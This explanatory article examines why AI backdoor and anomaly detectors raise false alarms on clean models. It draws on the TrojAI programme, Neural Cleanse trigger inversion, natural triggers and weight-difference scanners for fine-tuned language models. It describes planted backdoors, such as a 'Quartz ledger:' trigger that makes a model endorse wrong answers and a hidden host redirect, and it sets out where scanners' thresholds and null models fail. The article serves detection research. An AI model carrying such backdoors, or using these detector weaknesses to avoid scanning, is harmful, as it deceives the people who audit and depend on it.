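# Benign Quirks Mistaken for Tampering in AI Anomaly Detection

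## What an anomaly alarm shows and what it leaves open

In AI security, an anomaly detector scores how far a model, an input or a dataset departs from a reference for what is normal, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers and companies use such detectors to search for hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model, for deception by a model, and for interference with a model's data or instructions. Detectors are useful because the searcher does not need to know in advance what the attack looks like. However, ordinary training also produces models that look unlike the rest.

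Many organisations download models that strangers have fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower task. In a small experiment from November 2026, described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) built a scanner that examines the weights of such a model, the numbers that training adjusts, without running it. The scanner flagged every backdoored model in the study, but it also flagged two clean ones, with scores 5% and 6% above the alarm threshold. Unlike the other clean models, these two had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that governs how far each training step moves the weights. An auditor who had downloaded one of them would have seen an alarm and had no way to tell whether a backdoor or a low learning rate had caused it.

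A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody deliberately plants in a model and that a particular input, called the trigger, switches on. The trigger can be a word, phrase, image patch or context. One of Khilar's models answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But when the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested, such as that Quito is the capital of Peru. Ordinary testing would not reveal this unless the tester guessed the phrase.

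Tampering is any deliberate, unauthorised alteration of a model, its data, its instructions or the measurements taken of it, such as planting a backdoor. A benign quirk is odd behaviour, or odd internals, that ordinary training produces without anyone intending to deceive or sabotage. "Benign" refers to the quirk's origin, so the quirk may still do harm, and a developer may have good reason to fix it.

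An anomaly detector needs a null model, which describes what results look like when nobody has tampered with anything. Analysts usually estimate it from a reference set of clean cases. Khilar uses a small set of at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base model. For each token in the vocabulary (a word or a piece of one), the scanner measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on that token. It then subtracts the average for the clean models and divides by their standard deviation. Without this step the scores are close to useless, because most of the raw score reflects the shared base model. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78.

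The same step explains the two false alarms. Khilar had measured the scanner's false alarms only on models from one training recipe, so a clean model from another recipe fell outside the range that counted as normal. When Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to the size typical of clean models, both false alarms disappeared and the scanner still flagged every backdoored model in that run.

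### Departure, cause and intent

The sentence "the scanner found a backdoor" combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the data do not fit the null model. The second is that a specific cause, such as poisoned training examples, produced the misfit. The third is that someone caused it deliberately and without authorization.

A detector tests only whether a model departs from the null model. It compares a score with a threshold, so it cannot distinguish between two causes that raise the score by the same amount. Khilar's scanner correctly flagged the slowly trained models as departures from its null model, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that they had backdoors.

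Some scanners also collect evidence about the cause of an anomaly. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that gets a suspect model to repeat fragments of its training data, searches the fragments for possible triggers, and then runs the model with and without each one. If a short phrase turns a range of ordinary answers into one fixed reply, the auditor learns much more than from a high anomaly score alone. But the test shows only that the phrase triggers the reply, not that someone planted it. Clean models can contain natural triggers, which are input features that work like a trigger although nobody planted them.

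An alarm is even weaker evidence of intent. Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoored model by its behaviour, as one whose outputs follow one distribution when the trigger is in the input and another when it is not. The definition does not specify who caused this, and the paper acknowledges that a well-meaning user may include poisoned data by accident. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a companion article for general readers, likewise lists "malicious activities or benign failures" as possible sources of backdoor-like behaviour.

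In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviewed one-page summaries of how fine-tuning had changed other models' weights. The planted behaviour was a redirect that replaced one internet host with another. The reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, but only one when its brief described the redirect as intended. The weight changes were the same in both conditions, and only the information about authorisation differed. That information has to come from direct records of the training process, such as training logs, the training data or a developer's instructions.

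### How often a detector is wrong

At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate is the share of tampered cases that trigger an alarm, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so improving one rate risks worsening the other unless the scores separate tampered from clean cases perfectly.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) on their main task and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 5% from a rate of zero. A scanner with a true rate of 5% would raise no alarms on 13 clean models about half the time (0.95^13 ≈ 0.51).

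A false-positive rate also depends as much on the clean cases tested as on the detector. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that look for AI agents following instructions an attacker has planted in material the agents read, such as an email or web page. One detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", the harmless sessions in the benchmark that are difficult to tell from attacks. Anyone who quotes either rate should say which clean cases it was measured on, since benign quirks are hard negatives almost by definition.

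Many papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, it does not show how the detector performs at the threshold somebody will use. It also does not account for how common bad cases are, which matters a good deal in practice.

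### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 models in a repository have backdoors, a base rate of 0.1%. A scanner with a detection rate of 88% finds about 9 of the 10. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags about 500 of the 9,990 clean models. Of the roughly 509 flagged models, 9 have backdoors, or under 2%. The 88% comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues. The 5% and the base rate are assumptions, and nobody has a reliable figure for the share of backdoored models in real repositories.

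The general formula, with b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, is:

share of alarms that are correct = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This share is the detector's precision. The table keeps the scanner exactly as it was and changes only the number of backdoored models.

| Backdoored models among 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
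| 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 88 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 880 | 450 | 66% |
| 5,000 | 4,400 | 250 | 95% |

The bottom row resembles a research benchmark. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models built for testing detectors, roughly half of them backdoored. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Balanced test sets work well for measuring detection and false-positive rates because they contain plenty of both kinds of case. However, precision measured on such a set applies only where half of all models are bad. A buyer who reads that 95% of alarms were correct on a benchmark and expects the same from a repository could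 overestimate precision by a factor of more than fifty.

Abbasi and colleagues calculated the effect for their own detectors. With attacks in 2% of sessions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Against hard negatives alone, its precision at the same attack rate fell to 3.9%.

Even with better error rates, most alarms can be false when backdoors are rare. The reviewer in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* detected 85% of backdoors and flagged 7 of 320 clean updates, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. At those rates, about 4% of its alarms would be correct in the repository with 10 backdoors. For half of the 88% scanner's alarms to be correct there, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or fewer than one clean model in a thousand.

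The alarm is still useful as a first scan. In the example, it raises the probability that a model has a backdoor from 0.1% to 1.7%, and it narrows 10,000 models to about 500 that deserve a closer look while keeping nearly all the backdoored ones. That is a reasonable result for a scan that takes few resources, but a 1.7% probability is a poor basis for accusing a developer.

### What a p-value means

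Statisticians often measure how unusual a result is with a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that unusual if the null model were true. A detector that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will flag about 5% of clean cases, provided the null model is accurate.

A p-value of 0.05 means that a clean model would produce a result at least this extreme 5% of the time. This is different from the probability that the model is clean, which also depends on the base rate of tampering and the detection rate. In the repository example, 5% of clean models raise an alarm, yet about 98% of the models that raise an alarm are clean.

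A second limit is that the null model may not suit the model being tested. The repository calculation assumes a known, steady rate of false alarms. The errors on Khilar's slowly trained models were of a different kind, because the reference set contained nothing like them. Adding more clean models from the same recipe would have made the null model more precise but no more suitable for these two. A very small p-value is strong evidence that the null model does not describe the suspect model, but the reason may be only that the analyst chose the wrong comparison.

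With a small reference set, the most direct way to calculate a p-value cannot produce a very small one. This method counts how many clean cases score at least as high as the suspect. With n clean cases, its usual version cannot give a value below 1/(n + 1), which is about 7% for thirteen clean models and 17% for five. An analyst who reports one in a million from so few models has assumed a shape for the tail of the distribution, and the figure is only as reliable as that assumption.

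### Many tests, more false alarms

So far, each model has been given only one test. In real investigations, auditors run many, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm. This effect is called multiplicity. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a clean model, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that none of them raises an alarm is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore about 64%.

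The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 5% across the 20 tests, each must use a level of 0.25%. The overall rate stays within 5% even when the tests overlap, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never greater than the sum of the tests' separate chances. However, the correction makes each test less sensitive. When the tests largely repeat one another, it is stricter than necessary and may cause a real backdoor to be missed.

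This problem arises on a large scale in scanners. The main model in Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Testing each one separately at the 5% level would flag around 2,460 tokens in a clean model, and a Bonferroni correction would require a significance level of about one in a million per token, far stricter than a few clean models can support. Khilar instead compares the highest score anywhere in the scan with the highest scores that the same scan produces on clean models. This accounts for the size of the search because each highest score comes from the same number of tests, but it still relies on clean models that resemble the suspect.

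No formula of this kind corrects for an analyst choosing a test after looking at the data. Bochsler, Medzihorsky and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods*, give the example of an investigator who notices that many vote totals end in 0 or 5 and only then tests whether those digits are too frequent. Formally, the investigator runs one test, but they would have tested a different pattern if they had noticed that one first, and nobody can count how many other patterns could have led to a test.

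That example comes from election forensics, the statistical search for fraud in reported results, which faces the same inference problem as the search for backdoors. Its null model describes an honest election, and results may depart from that model because of stuffed ballot boxes, the geography of party support or poll workers who round their figures. The field also has a longer record than backdoor detection of public disputes in which rival analysts have argued over the same numbers.

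## The TrojAI programme: clean models that looked backdoored

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to test backdoor detectors on models whose history the testers knew. IARPA wanted a way to inspect finished models without access to their training data. Reese and colleagues published the programme's final report in January 2026.

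The programme ran as a series of competitions, or rounds. For each round, evaluators trained clean and backdoored models, released some with labels so that research teams could build detectors, and kept the rest secret. Teams submitted their detectors as software, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran on the secret models in a sealed, offline environment. This stopped researchers from working out the answers by hand. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes the first four rounds as image rounds, in which most models classified artificial traffic signs placed on street scenes. Text models followed, and later rounds added object detection, malware analysis and large language models. The organisers told teams in advance what types and sizes of trigger to expect, which a buyer inspecting an unfamiliar model would not know.

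The evaluators knew which models were clean, so they could identify every false alarm. There were many, and Reese and colleagues call false positives "a major issue" throughout the programme. A network that keeps misclassifying one kind of image may have a backdoor, but it may also be badly trained or vulnerable to adversarial examples. These are inputs altered after training to make a network err without tampering with the network itself. The evaluators tried to limit poor training and adversarial vulnerability by requiring high accuracy and by using adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs altered to fool it. Even so, teams had to write filters to remove false alarms, many of which turned out to be ordinary misclassification.

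Early rounds ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that gave a clean model a 99.9% chance of having a backdoor was penalised 6.9, against 2.3 for one that put the chance at 90%. Some teams therefore spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities. In round 12, one team achieved the lowest cross-entropy with a detector that returned only 0 or 0.92, although another of the team's submissions separated clean from backdoored models better (an AUROC of 0.992 against 0.958). The programme later made AUROC its main measure.

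The programme produced two kinds of detector. Weight analysis, which Khilar's scanner also uses, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, and it worked best on smaller models when the analyst had a reference set. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that would switch on a backdoor. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the competition. It is also the most directly exposed to natural triggers, because a search for inputs that change a model's answer can succeed in a clean model too.

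### How trigger inversion works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of trigger inversion that researchers still use as a baseline, as in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026). Suppose an attacker trains a traffic-sign classifier to classify any sign with a small white square on it as a speed limit. Making a clean classifier label every other sign as a speed limit should take a large change to the images, but a patch about the size of the square is enough for the backdoored one. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign other signs to that class, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

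The search starts with one class as the possible target. It adjusts a pattern Δ, which holds the patch's colours, and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it. For a clean image x, the altered image is:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The algorithm then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise:

classification error for the target class + λ × (sum of the mask values)

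The first term falls as the model assigns more of the altered images to the target class, and the second falls as the patch shrinks. The weight λ balances the two, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the patch still sends more than 99% of the clean images to the target class.

After repeating the search for every class, the algorithm has one patch size per class. It finds the median size, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each class then receives an anomaly index:

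anomaly index = |patch size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

In an invented example, seven classes have patch sizes of 14, 70, 76, 80, 85, 91 and 98. The median is 80 and the MAD is 10, so the class at 14 has an index of 66/14.8, or about 4.5, while the class at 98 has an index of only 1.2. An ordinary standard deviation would be much larger than the MAD because the outlier would inflate it.

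The method needs no reference set of clean models. It builds its null model from the other classes in the suspect model, so an unusual learning rate or architecture that affects all classes alike should have little effect on the result. However, it assumes that no class in a clean model is much easier to reach than the others.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. All six backdoored models scored above 3 and all the clean ones below 2. However, two of the attacks started from the same clean model, so the test included only five different clean models. The method also flagged classes inside backdoored models that the attacker had not targeted. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it found the real target but also flagged 23 others. Wang and colleagues do not consider this a practical problem, because those classes were more vulnerable and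 repairing them reduced accuracy by less than 1%. That is a reasonable answer for somebody who wants to repair a model, but it does not help an investigator who wants to know which classes an attacker targeted.

### Forty-three chances of a false alarm

Neural Cleanse tests every class, so it has the multiplicity problem. Wang and colleagues justify the threshold of 2 by saying that a value above it has a greater than 95% probability of being an outlier, which is a common misreading of a p-value. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre.

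The traffic-sign model has 43 classes. As an illustration, suppose that the patch sizes in a clean model are independent and normally distributed, and that the index measures their spread accurately. The chance of at least one false alarm is then:

1 − (1 − 0.0228)^43 ≈ 63%

With 10 classes the figure would be about 21%, and with 1,283 a false alarm would be almost certain. But real patch sizes don't fit the assumptions behind these figures, because they cannot fall below zero and their distribution is lopsided. The clean version of the 1,283-class face model also raised no alarm. The 63% is therefore not an estimate of Neural Cleanse's false-positive rate.

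The later paper *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that an index threshold of 2 "sometimes leads to very high false positive rates". Under the same idealised assumptions, a Bonferroni correction for 43 classes would raise the threshold to about 3.05, but more backdoors would then be missed, especially those with large triggers. In the traffic-sign model, a square trigger larger than 14 by 14 pixels already pushed the index below 2.

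The problem grows when a backdoor affects only some classes. A trigger might make a model read stop signs as speed limits without affecting how it reads other signs. To find such backdoors, Wang and colleagues propose a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. With 43 classes, that means 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches. At a threshold of 2, the idealised calculation gives about 41 false flags in a clean model, and keeping the overall false-positive rate at 5% would require a threshold of about 4. Many TrojAI models had triggers of this kind. Cheng and colleagues tested the original Neural Cleanse on 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each type of attack. It classified 88% of the models correctly when the trigger worked on every class, but only 53%, close to chance, when the trigger was limited to one source class.

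### Natural triggers

A stricter threshold can deal with chance variation between classes, but not with a clean model in which one class really is easy to reach. In an example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse reconstructed a trigger from a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The trigger looked like an actual airplane and made the model answer "airplane". The paper also shows that Neural Cleanse can find a nearly perfect trigger, called a natural trigger, for a class that nobody has poisoned. A natural trigger may just be a compact picture of what the model has learned to associate with the class.

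*EX-RAY* (2021) describes a filter that one of the TrojAI teams developed for these cases. It starts with a patch, found by another scanner, that makes the model classify images of class A as class B. The filter looks for the smallest set of internal features that separates ordinary images of the two classes. Swapping the values of these features between an A image and a B image must also swap the model's answers. The filter then finds the features that separate A images with the patch from A images without it. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch reproduces an ordinary difference between the classes, and the filter treats it as natural.

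Reese and colleagues illustrate this with two people whose faces differ only in the nose. A patch that adds the second person's nose to photographs of the first would count as natural. They report that the filter improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25% and another scanner's by 17% to 41%.

The filter can be wrong in both directions, though. Attackers can use ordinary features as triggers, for example by mislabelling training photographs that happen to contain a red car, and a filter that compares features might classify such a trigger as natural. It might also classify a natural trigger as planted if the trigger does not resemble the usual differences between the two classes.

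### Clean models that fooled most teams

A group at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that had misled several detectors at once. Reese and colleagues describe how the group took each team's best submission in a round, if it met a minimum standard, and counted how many of these detectors classified each model correctly. The group considered a clean model a candidate for having a natural vulnerability if at most half of the detectors classified it correctly.

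| Round | Candidates | Clean models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 50 | 14% |
| 2 | 2 | 72 | 3% |
| 3 | 11 | 144 | 8% |
| 4 | 6 | 144 | 4% |
| 5 | 36 | 252 | 14% |
| 6 | 16 | 240 | 7% |
| 7 | 8 | 192 | 4% |
| 8 | 7 | 180 | 4% |
| 9 | 22 | 216 | 10% |
| 10 | 8 | 72 | 11% |
| 11 | 1 | 108 | 1% |
| 12 | 2 | 60 | 3% |

Altogether, 126 of 1,730 clean models were candidates, or about 7%. A model counts only when at least half of the teams misjudged it, so these shares are not the false-positive rate of any one detector. A share like 14% is therefore more troubling than the same false-positive rate in a single detector. If five teams each had a false-positive rate of 10% and made their mistakes independently, at least three would be wrong about the same clean model less than 1% of the time. The detectors seem to have shared some weaknesses, so a buyer who ran several and took a majority vote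 would have gained less protection than if their errors had been independent.

The group then used a permutation test to check whether the candidates had anything in common. For a given setting, such as the number of classes, it drew 10,000 random sets of clean models, each as large as the set of candidates. It measured how far the candidates' values were from those of the random sets, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, and did the same for each random set against the others. If the candidates were further away than 95% of the random sets, the group called the difference significant.

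In round 4, the only setting that passed was epsilon, the largest alteration that adversarial training may make to an input. Candidates tended to have a larger epsilon than the other clean models. This is weak evidence by itself, because there were only six candidates and a separate test for each setting. But the 36 candidates in round 5 also tended to have a larger epsilon, and half of them were trained on the same one of eleven possible datasets, a collection of Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food. Candidates in rounds 6 and 9 also tended to share a single training dataset.

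These patterns do not show that strong adversarial training or a particular dataset caused the false alarms. They did not appear in every round, and many clean models with the same settings were not flagged. The dataset link has at least two possible explanations: grocery reviews may teach a model exploitable shortcuts, or they may differ so much from the other data that the detectors generalised badly. In the second case, the false alarms would resemble those on Khilar's slowly trained models. Reese and colleagues add that they would need further analysis to establish whether the candidates had any natural vulnerabilities.

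The role of adversarial training is hard to determine for another reason. Reese and colleagues say that natural triggers were common in round 2, when the evaluators did not use adversarial training, which suggests that the training removes some of them. In later rounds, however, more adversarial training was associated with more false alarms. It may remove some small natural triggers while also making a model look unfamiliar to detectors, but nobody tested this explanation in the programme. It is also unclear why the evaluators used adversarial training. One chapter of the report says it was to make backdoors easier to distinguish from adversarial examples, and another says it was to help training converge.

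Natural triggers may have been common in Round 2, but only 2 of its 72 clean models caused false alarms in half of the teams' best detectors. One possible reason is that those detectors already included filters against natural triggers. If so, the table counts only the false alarms that the filters missed.

### Searching clean models for triggers

The evaluators used round 11, the last image-classification round, to test whether clean models contained anything like a planted trigger. Its planted triggers were either coloured polygons on the traffic sign or filters that changed the look of the whole image. The experiment concentrated on patches because teams had mainly used trigger inversion to find the polygons. For both clean and backdoored models, the evaluators optimised patches to make the model misclassify signs and to push the errors towards the same wrong answer.

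The evaluators tried patches in two positions, with three sizes in each. Background patches sat in the top right corner of a 256-by-256-pixel image and measured 48, 32 or 16 pixels across. Foreground patches lay on the sign itself and covered 50–75%, 35–50% or 5–15% of it. The smallest foreground patches matched the planted polygons most closely. The evaluators repeated each attack five times from different random starting points.

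Large patches worked on both clean and backdoored models. The largest background patch worked consistently, probably because the model treated it as the main sign in the picture. The smallest usually worked less than 20% of the time, though it did much better against some models. Small patches on the sign worked better on average than small ones in the background. Across all these attacks, success rates were broadly similar for clean and backdoored models, though slightly lower on average for the backdoored ones.

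The one clear difference was that only the backdoored models had a group of small and medium foreground patches with unusually high success rates. Many of the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time were rediscovered versions of the planted trigger. When the attack started from a class that had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches led to the same wrong answer as that trigger, and most of the rediscovered triggers looked like the originals. Once the evaluators removed every patch that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models had similar success rates in all six conditions.

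The content of the patch also mattered. The evaluators replaced the optimised patches with plain black, random noise or a traffic sign that the model had never seen. Black and noise patches had no effect in the background. Black patches sometimes worked on the sign, but optimised ones always did better. Covering part of a sign was therefore not enough to produce a strong natural trigger. Finding one required the kind of search that a trigger-inversion scanner carries out.

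The planted triggers worked almost every time because the evaluators had designed them to. The optimised patches in clean models were less reliable, although some still succeeded often enough to cause concern. Reese and colleagues give 80% as an upper limit for certain small patches, but this conflicts with their own report of rediscovered triggers that exceeded it, so the 80% figure is less well supported than the general gap in reliability.

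Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack" and that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the programme's metrics. According to the same report's opening summary, however, natural trojans can potentially be exploited just like planted ones, "blurring the line between a flawed model and a maliciously attacked one".

The two statements are partly about different things, since the experiment compared how reliably triggers work and the summary is about whether an attacker could use them. A natural trigger that works half the time is weaker than a planted one, but it could still be dangerous in a self-driving car. A natural trigger also doesn't make the programme's labels wrong, because they record whether the evaluators had planted a backdoor.

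However, the experiment does not fully support the conclusion about the metrics. One aim was to test whether clean models with strong natural triggers were also the ones that raised false alarms. Round 11 was poorly suited to this test because only one of its 108 clean models was wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the teams. The experiment provides little evidence about round 5, where 36 clean models were flagged that often and the models processed text.

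### Are natural triggers as dangerous as planted ones?

An earlier study, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), firmly concluded that natural backdoors are dangerous. The team downloaded 56 models they took to be clean, most of them image classifiers, and used 20 known backdoor attacks as a guide to the kinds of trigger to look for. They found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model, while existing scanners found at most 65.

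Their definition requires that the model be accurate on ordinary inputs, that the trigger make it give the wrong answer, that the same transformation work on most inputs, and that a person still recognise the altered input correctly. In one image classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, covering 0.9% of the picture, caused 93.82% of 50,000 test images to be assigned to the same wrong class. A planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test samples to negative.

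Tao and colleagues call natural backdoors "as dangerous as" planted ones because attackers can exploit both equally. The examples make this plausible for an attacker who has a copy of the model and some sample inputs. Such an attacker can take their time searching for a trigger and doesn't need to interfere with training. But the claim is too broad if it means that natural triggers are generally as reliable as planted ones. The 93.82% comes from a single example chosen to show what is possible, whereas the TrojAI experiment attacked a set of models with patches of fixed sizes. The round 11 models had also gone through adversarial training of varying strength, but that may not explain much of the difference in results, since Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which greater robustness did little to remove such vulnerabilities.

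Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. Reese and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a classifier trained on satellite photographs in which schools often have football pitches and military bases rarely do. The classifier may learn to treat a pitch as a sign of a school, and an army could then disguise a base by building a pitch there.

The evaluators also looked for shortcuts in a real classifier of satellite images, which was right 67% of the time. Its error rate on military facilities differed by more than 14 standard errors between photographs taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and those taken at other times. They had tried hundreds of time windows and picked the most extreme result, but a gap that large is very unlikely to come from the search alone. The hour itself may not have been responsible, because photographs taken then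 might also differ in location or weather. The evaluators left for future work whether models with stronger shortcuts raise more false alarms.

If natural backdoors are as common as Tao and colleagues found, a scanner that flagged every model with a working trigger would flag nearly every model. The flags could still help a developer decide what to repair, and Tao and colleagues report that retraining removed the vulnerabilities they studied while reducing accuracy by less than 2%. But a flag would give an investigator almost no information about whether somebody had tampered with the model. The investigator would need to know how small and reliable the trigger is compared with those in clean models of the same kind, and whether the training data contain examples that somebody altered to create it.

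## Scanning fine-tuned language models for backdoors

Neural Cleanse can try each class of a classifier as the attacker's possible target. A similar search is impractical for a language model because it picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and a trigger may be several tokens long. But the auditor of a fine-tuned model often has a copy of its base model.

Some scanners subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and examine the difference. Others run the fine-tuned model and examine the text it produces or its attention patterns, which show how strongly it draws on each earlier token when processing a given one. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the model, so both kinds of scanner need a baseline for the changes that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

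### Measuring what fine-tuning changed

Khilar's scanner reads the early layers of the suspect. For each token in the vocabulary it calculates a raw score:

raw score = average length of ΔW · x

Here x is the vector that represents the token when it reaches a given layer, and ΔW is the difference between two weight matrices. Khilar measures x on the trusted base model, so the suspect model never has to run. If fine-tuning changed the weights to handle a particular token specially, ΔW should stretch that token's vector more than it stretches other tokens' vectors.

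The scanner subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune from the suspect's, rather than comparing the suspect only with the base model, because clean fine-tunes of one base model have much in common (their token rankings have a correlation of 0.78). It then makes the same comparison between every pair of clean models in the reference set, which gives each token an average and standard deviation for clean models. Five clean models provide ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent observations because each model appears in four of them.

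Khilar tested three backdoor designs with and without this standardisation. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all three designs with standardisation, but in none without it. When Khilar used clean models fine-tuned for a task unrelated to the suspect's, the scanner still ranked a trigger token first in all six designs tested. However, the slowly trained models show that not all clean fine-tunes of the same base model are suitable as a reference set.

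### Why slow training raised an alarm

It may seem odd that a smaller weight change should produce a higher score. The likely reason is the subtraction. Suppose that fine-tuning with the usual settings moves the weights by a shared amount c, plus something particular to each model. The difference between two clean models is then:

(c + a) − (c + b) = a − b

The shared part cancels. A model trained at a quarter of the learning rate moves only about a quarter as far, so its difference from the same clean model is roughly:

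(c/4 + a/4) − (c + b) = −3c/4 + a/4 − b

Three-quarters of the shared change remains, and no pair in the reference set contains a similar change. Khilar gives essentially this explanation for layers whose weights did not change, and it probably applies in a weaker form to slow training.

Khilar's remedy is to rescale each weight change to the size typical of clean models. In the equation above, this multiplies the suspect's change by about four, so c cancels again. Rescaling reduced the number of clean models flagged from 2 of 6 to 0 of 6. It also lowered the score of a backdoored model trained at twice the usual learning rate from 23 times the threshold to 11 times, so about half of the original score seems to have come from the learning rate.

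Khilar's original false-positive rate held for only one training recipe. In a real repository, the rate is an average over all the recipes people use. If 10% of the clean models in a repository were trained slowly, and a scanner flagged half of these and 2% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate would be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%, more than three times the 2% found by testing only ordinary models. Nearly three-quarters of the false alarms would come from the slowly trained models.

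Rescaling corrects a difference in size, but a recipe that moves the weights in a different direction, for example through another optimiser or data mix, might still cause false positives. Six clean models are also too few to settle this, since a scanner with a 39% false-positive rate would flag none of them about one time in twenty.

The threshold rests on little data. Khilar sets it at the highest score among clean models kept out of the reference set, and one of the three base models had only one such clean model. The highest scores of two clean models in the same layer differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0, so a score 5% or 6% above the threshold is well within ordinary variation. On the base model used for most of the experiments, working backdoors scored at least 2.2 times the threshold, so an auditor could reasonably have treated a score 6% above it as a reason to look further. On another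 base model, however, the weakest backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold, which leaves a much narrower range of scores that could be treated this way.

These results all come from models with at most half a billion parameters. In the TrojAI programme, weight analysis worked best on smaller models. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

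### Comparing an update with its brief

Even a perfect reference set would show only what clean fine-tuning usually does to the weights, not whether the owner had asked for an unusual change. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* adds this information through a brief, a few sentences describing what an update is supposed to do. In the study, a team that trusts a small code-writing model receives a fine-tuned version of it. A script turns the weight change into a page of 80 rows, each showing tokens that the change affects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reads the page, the brief and six example tasks. It flags the update if it assigns a probability above 50% to a security-relevant change outside the brief.

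The main backdoor made the model's code send web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". On one page, a row showed that the update promoted "invalid" where the model would normally write "test", which none of 22 clean reference updates did. The row's score of 9.9 on the page's measure of unusualness was unremarkable, since the highest-scoring rows of the clean reference updates ranged from 5.8 to 14.2. A simple script that used only the largest score flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates at its preset threshold.

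The reviewer succeeded by reading which word the update promoted and where. It flagged none of the 47 updates when the rows showing the redirect were missing from the page, but flagged 41 when the same number of other rows was missing.

The reviewer also compared the change with the exact wording of the brief. It flagged only one backdoored update when the brief allowed redirects to ".invalid", but 42 when the brief allowed redirects to a different domain. A reviewer that was more lenient whenever a brief mentioned redirects would have missed most of those 42.

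The brief is therefore part of the null model, alongside the clean reference updates. Like them, it can be wrong, though the study assumed it was correct. If a supplier moves a service to a new domain and the brief doesn't mention it, the scanner may flag authorised work. An overly broad brief may lead the scanner to miss a real backdoor.

### Clean updates and harmless hidden rules

The reviewer wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean updates, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to account for sample size, runs from about 1.1% to 4.5%. This is much firmer evidence than exists for most backdoor scanners. Each update had its own random seed and training data, so the interval covers ordinary variation between training runs.

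The study measured the 2.2% only with reference updates trained on the same kinds of task as the suspects and with the same settings, including the learning rate. The figure therefore does not cover a change in this training recipe, and Khilar's original error rate has the same restriction.

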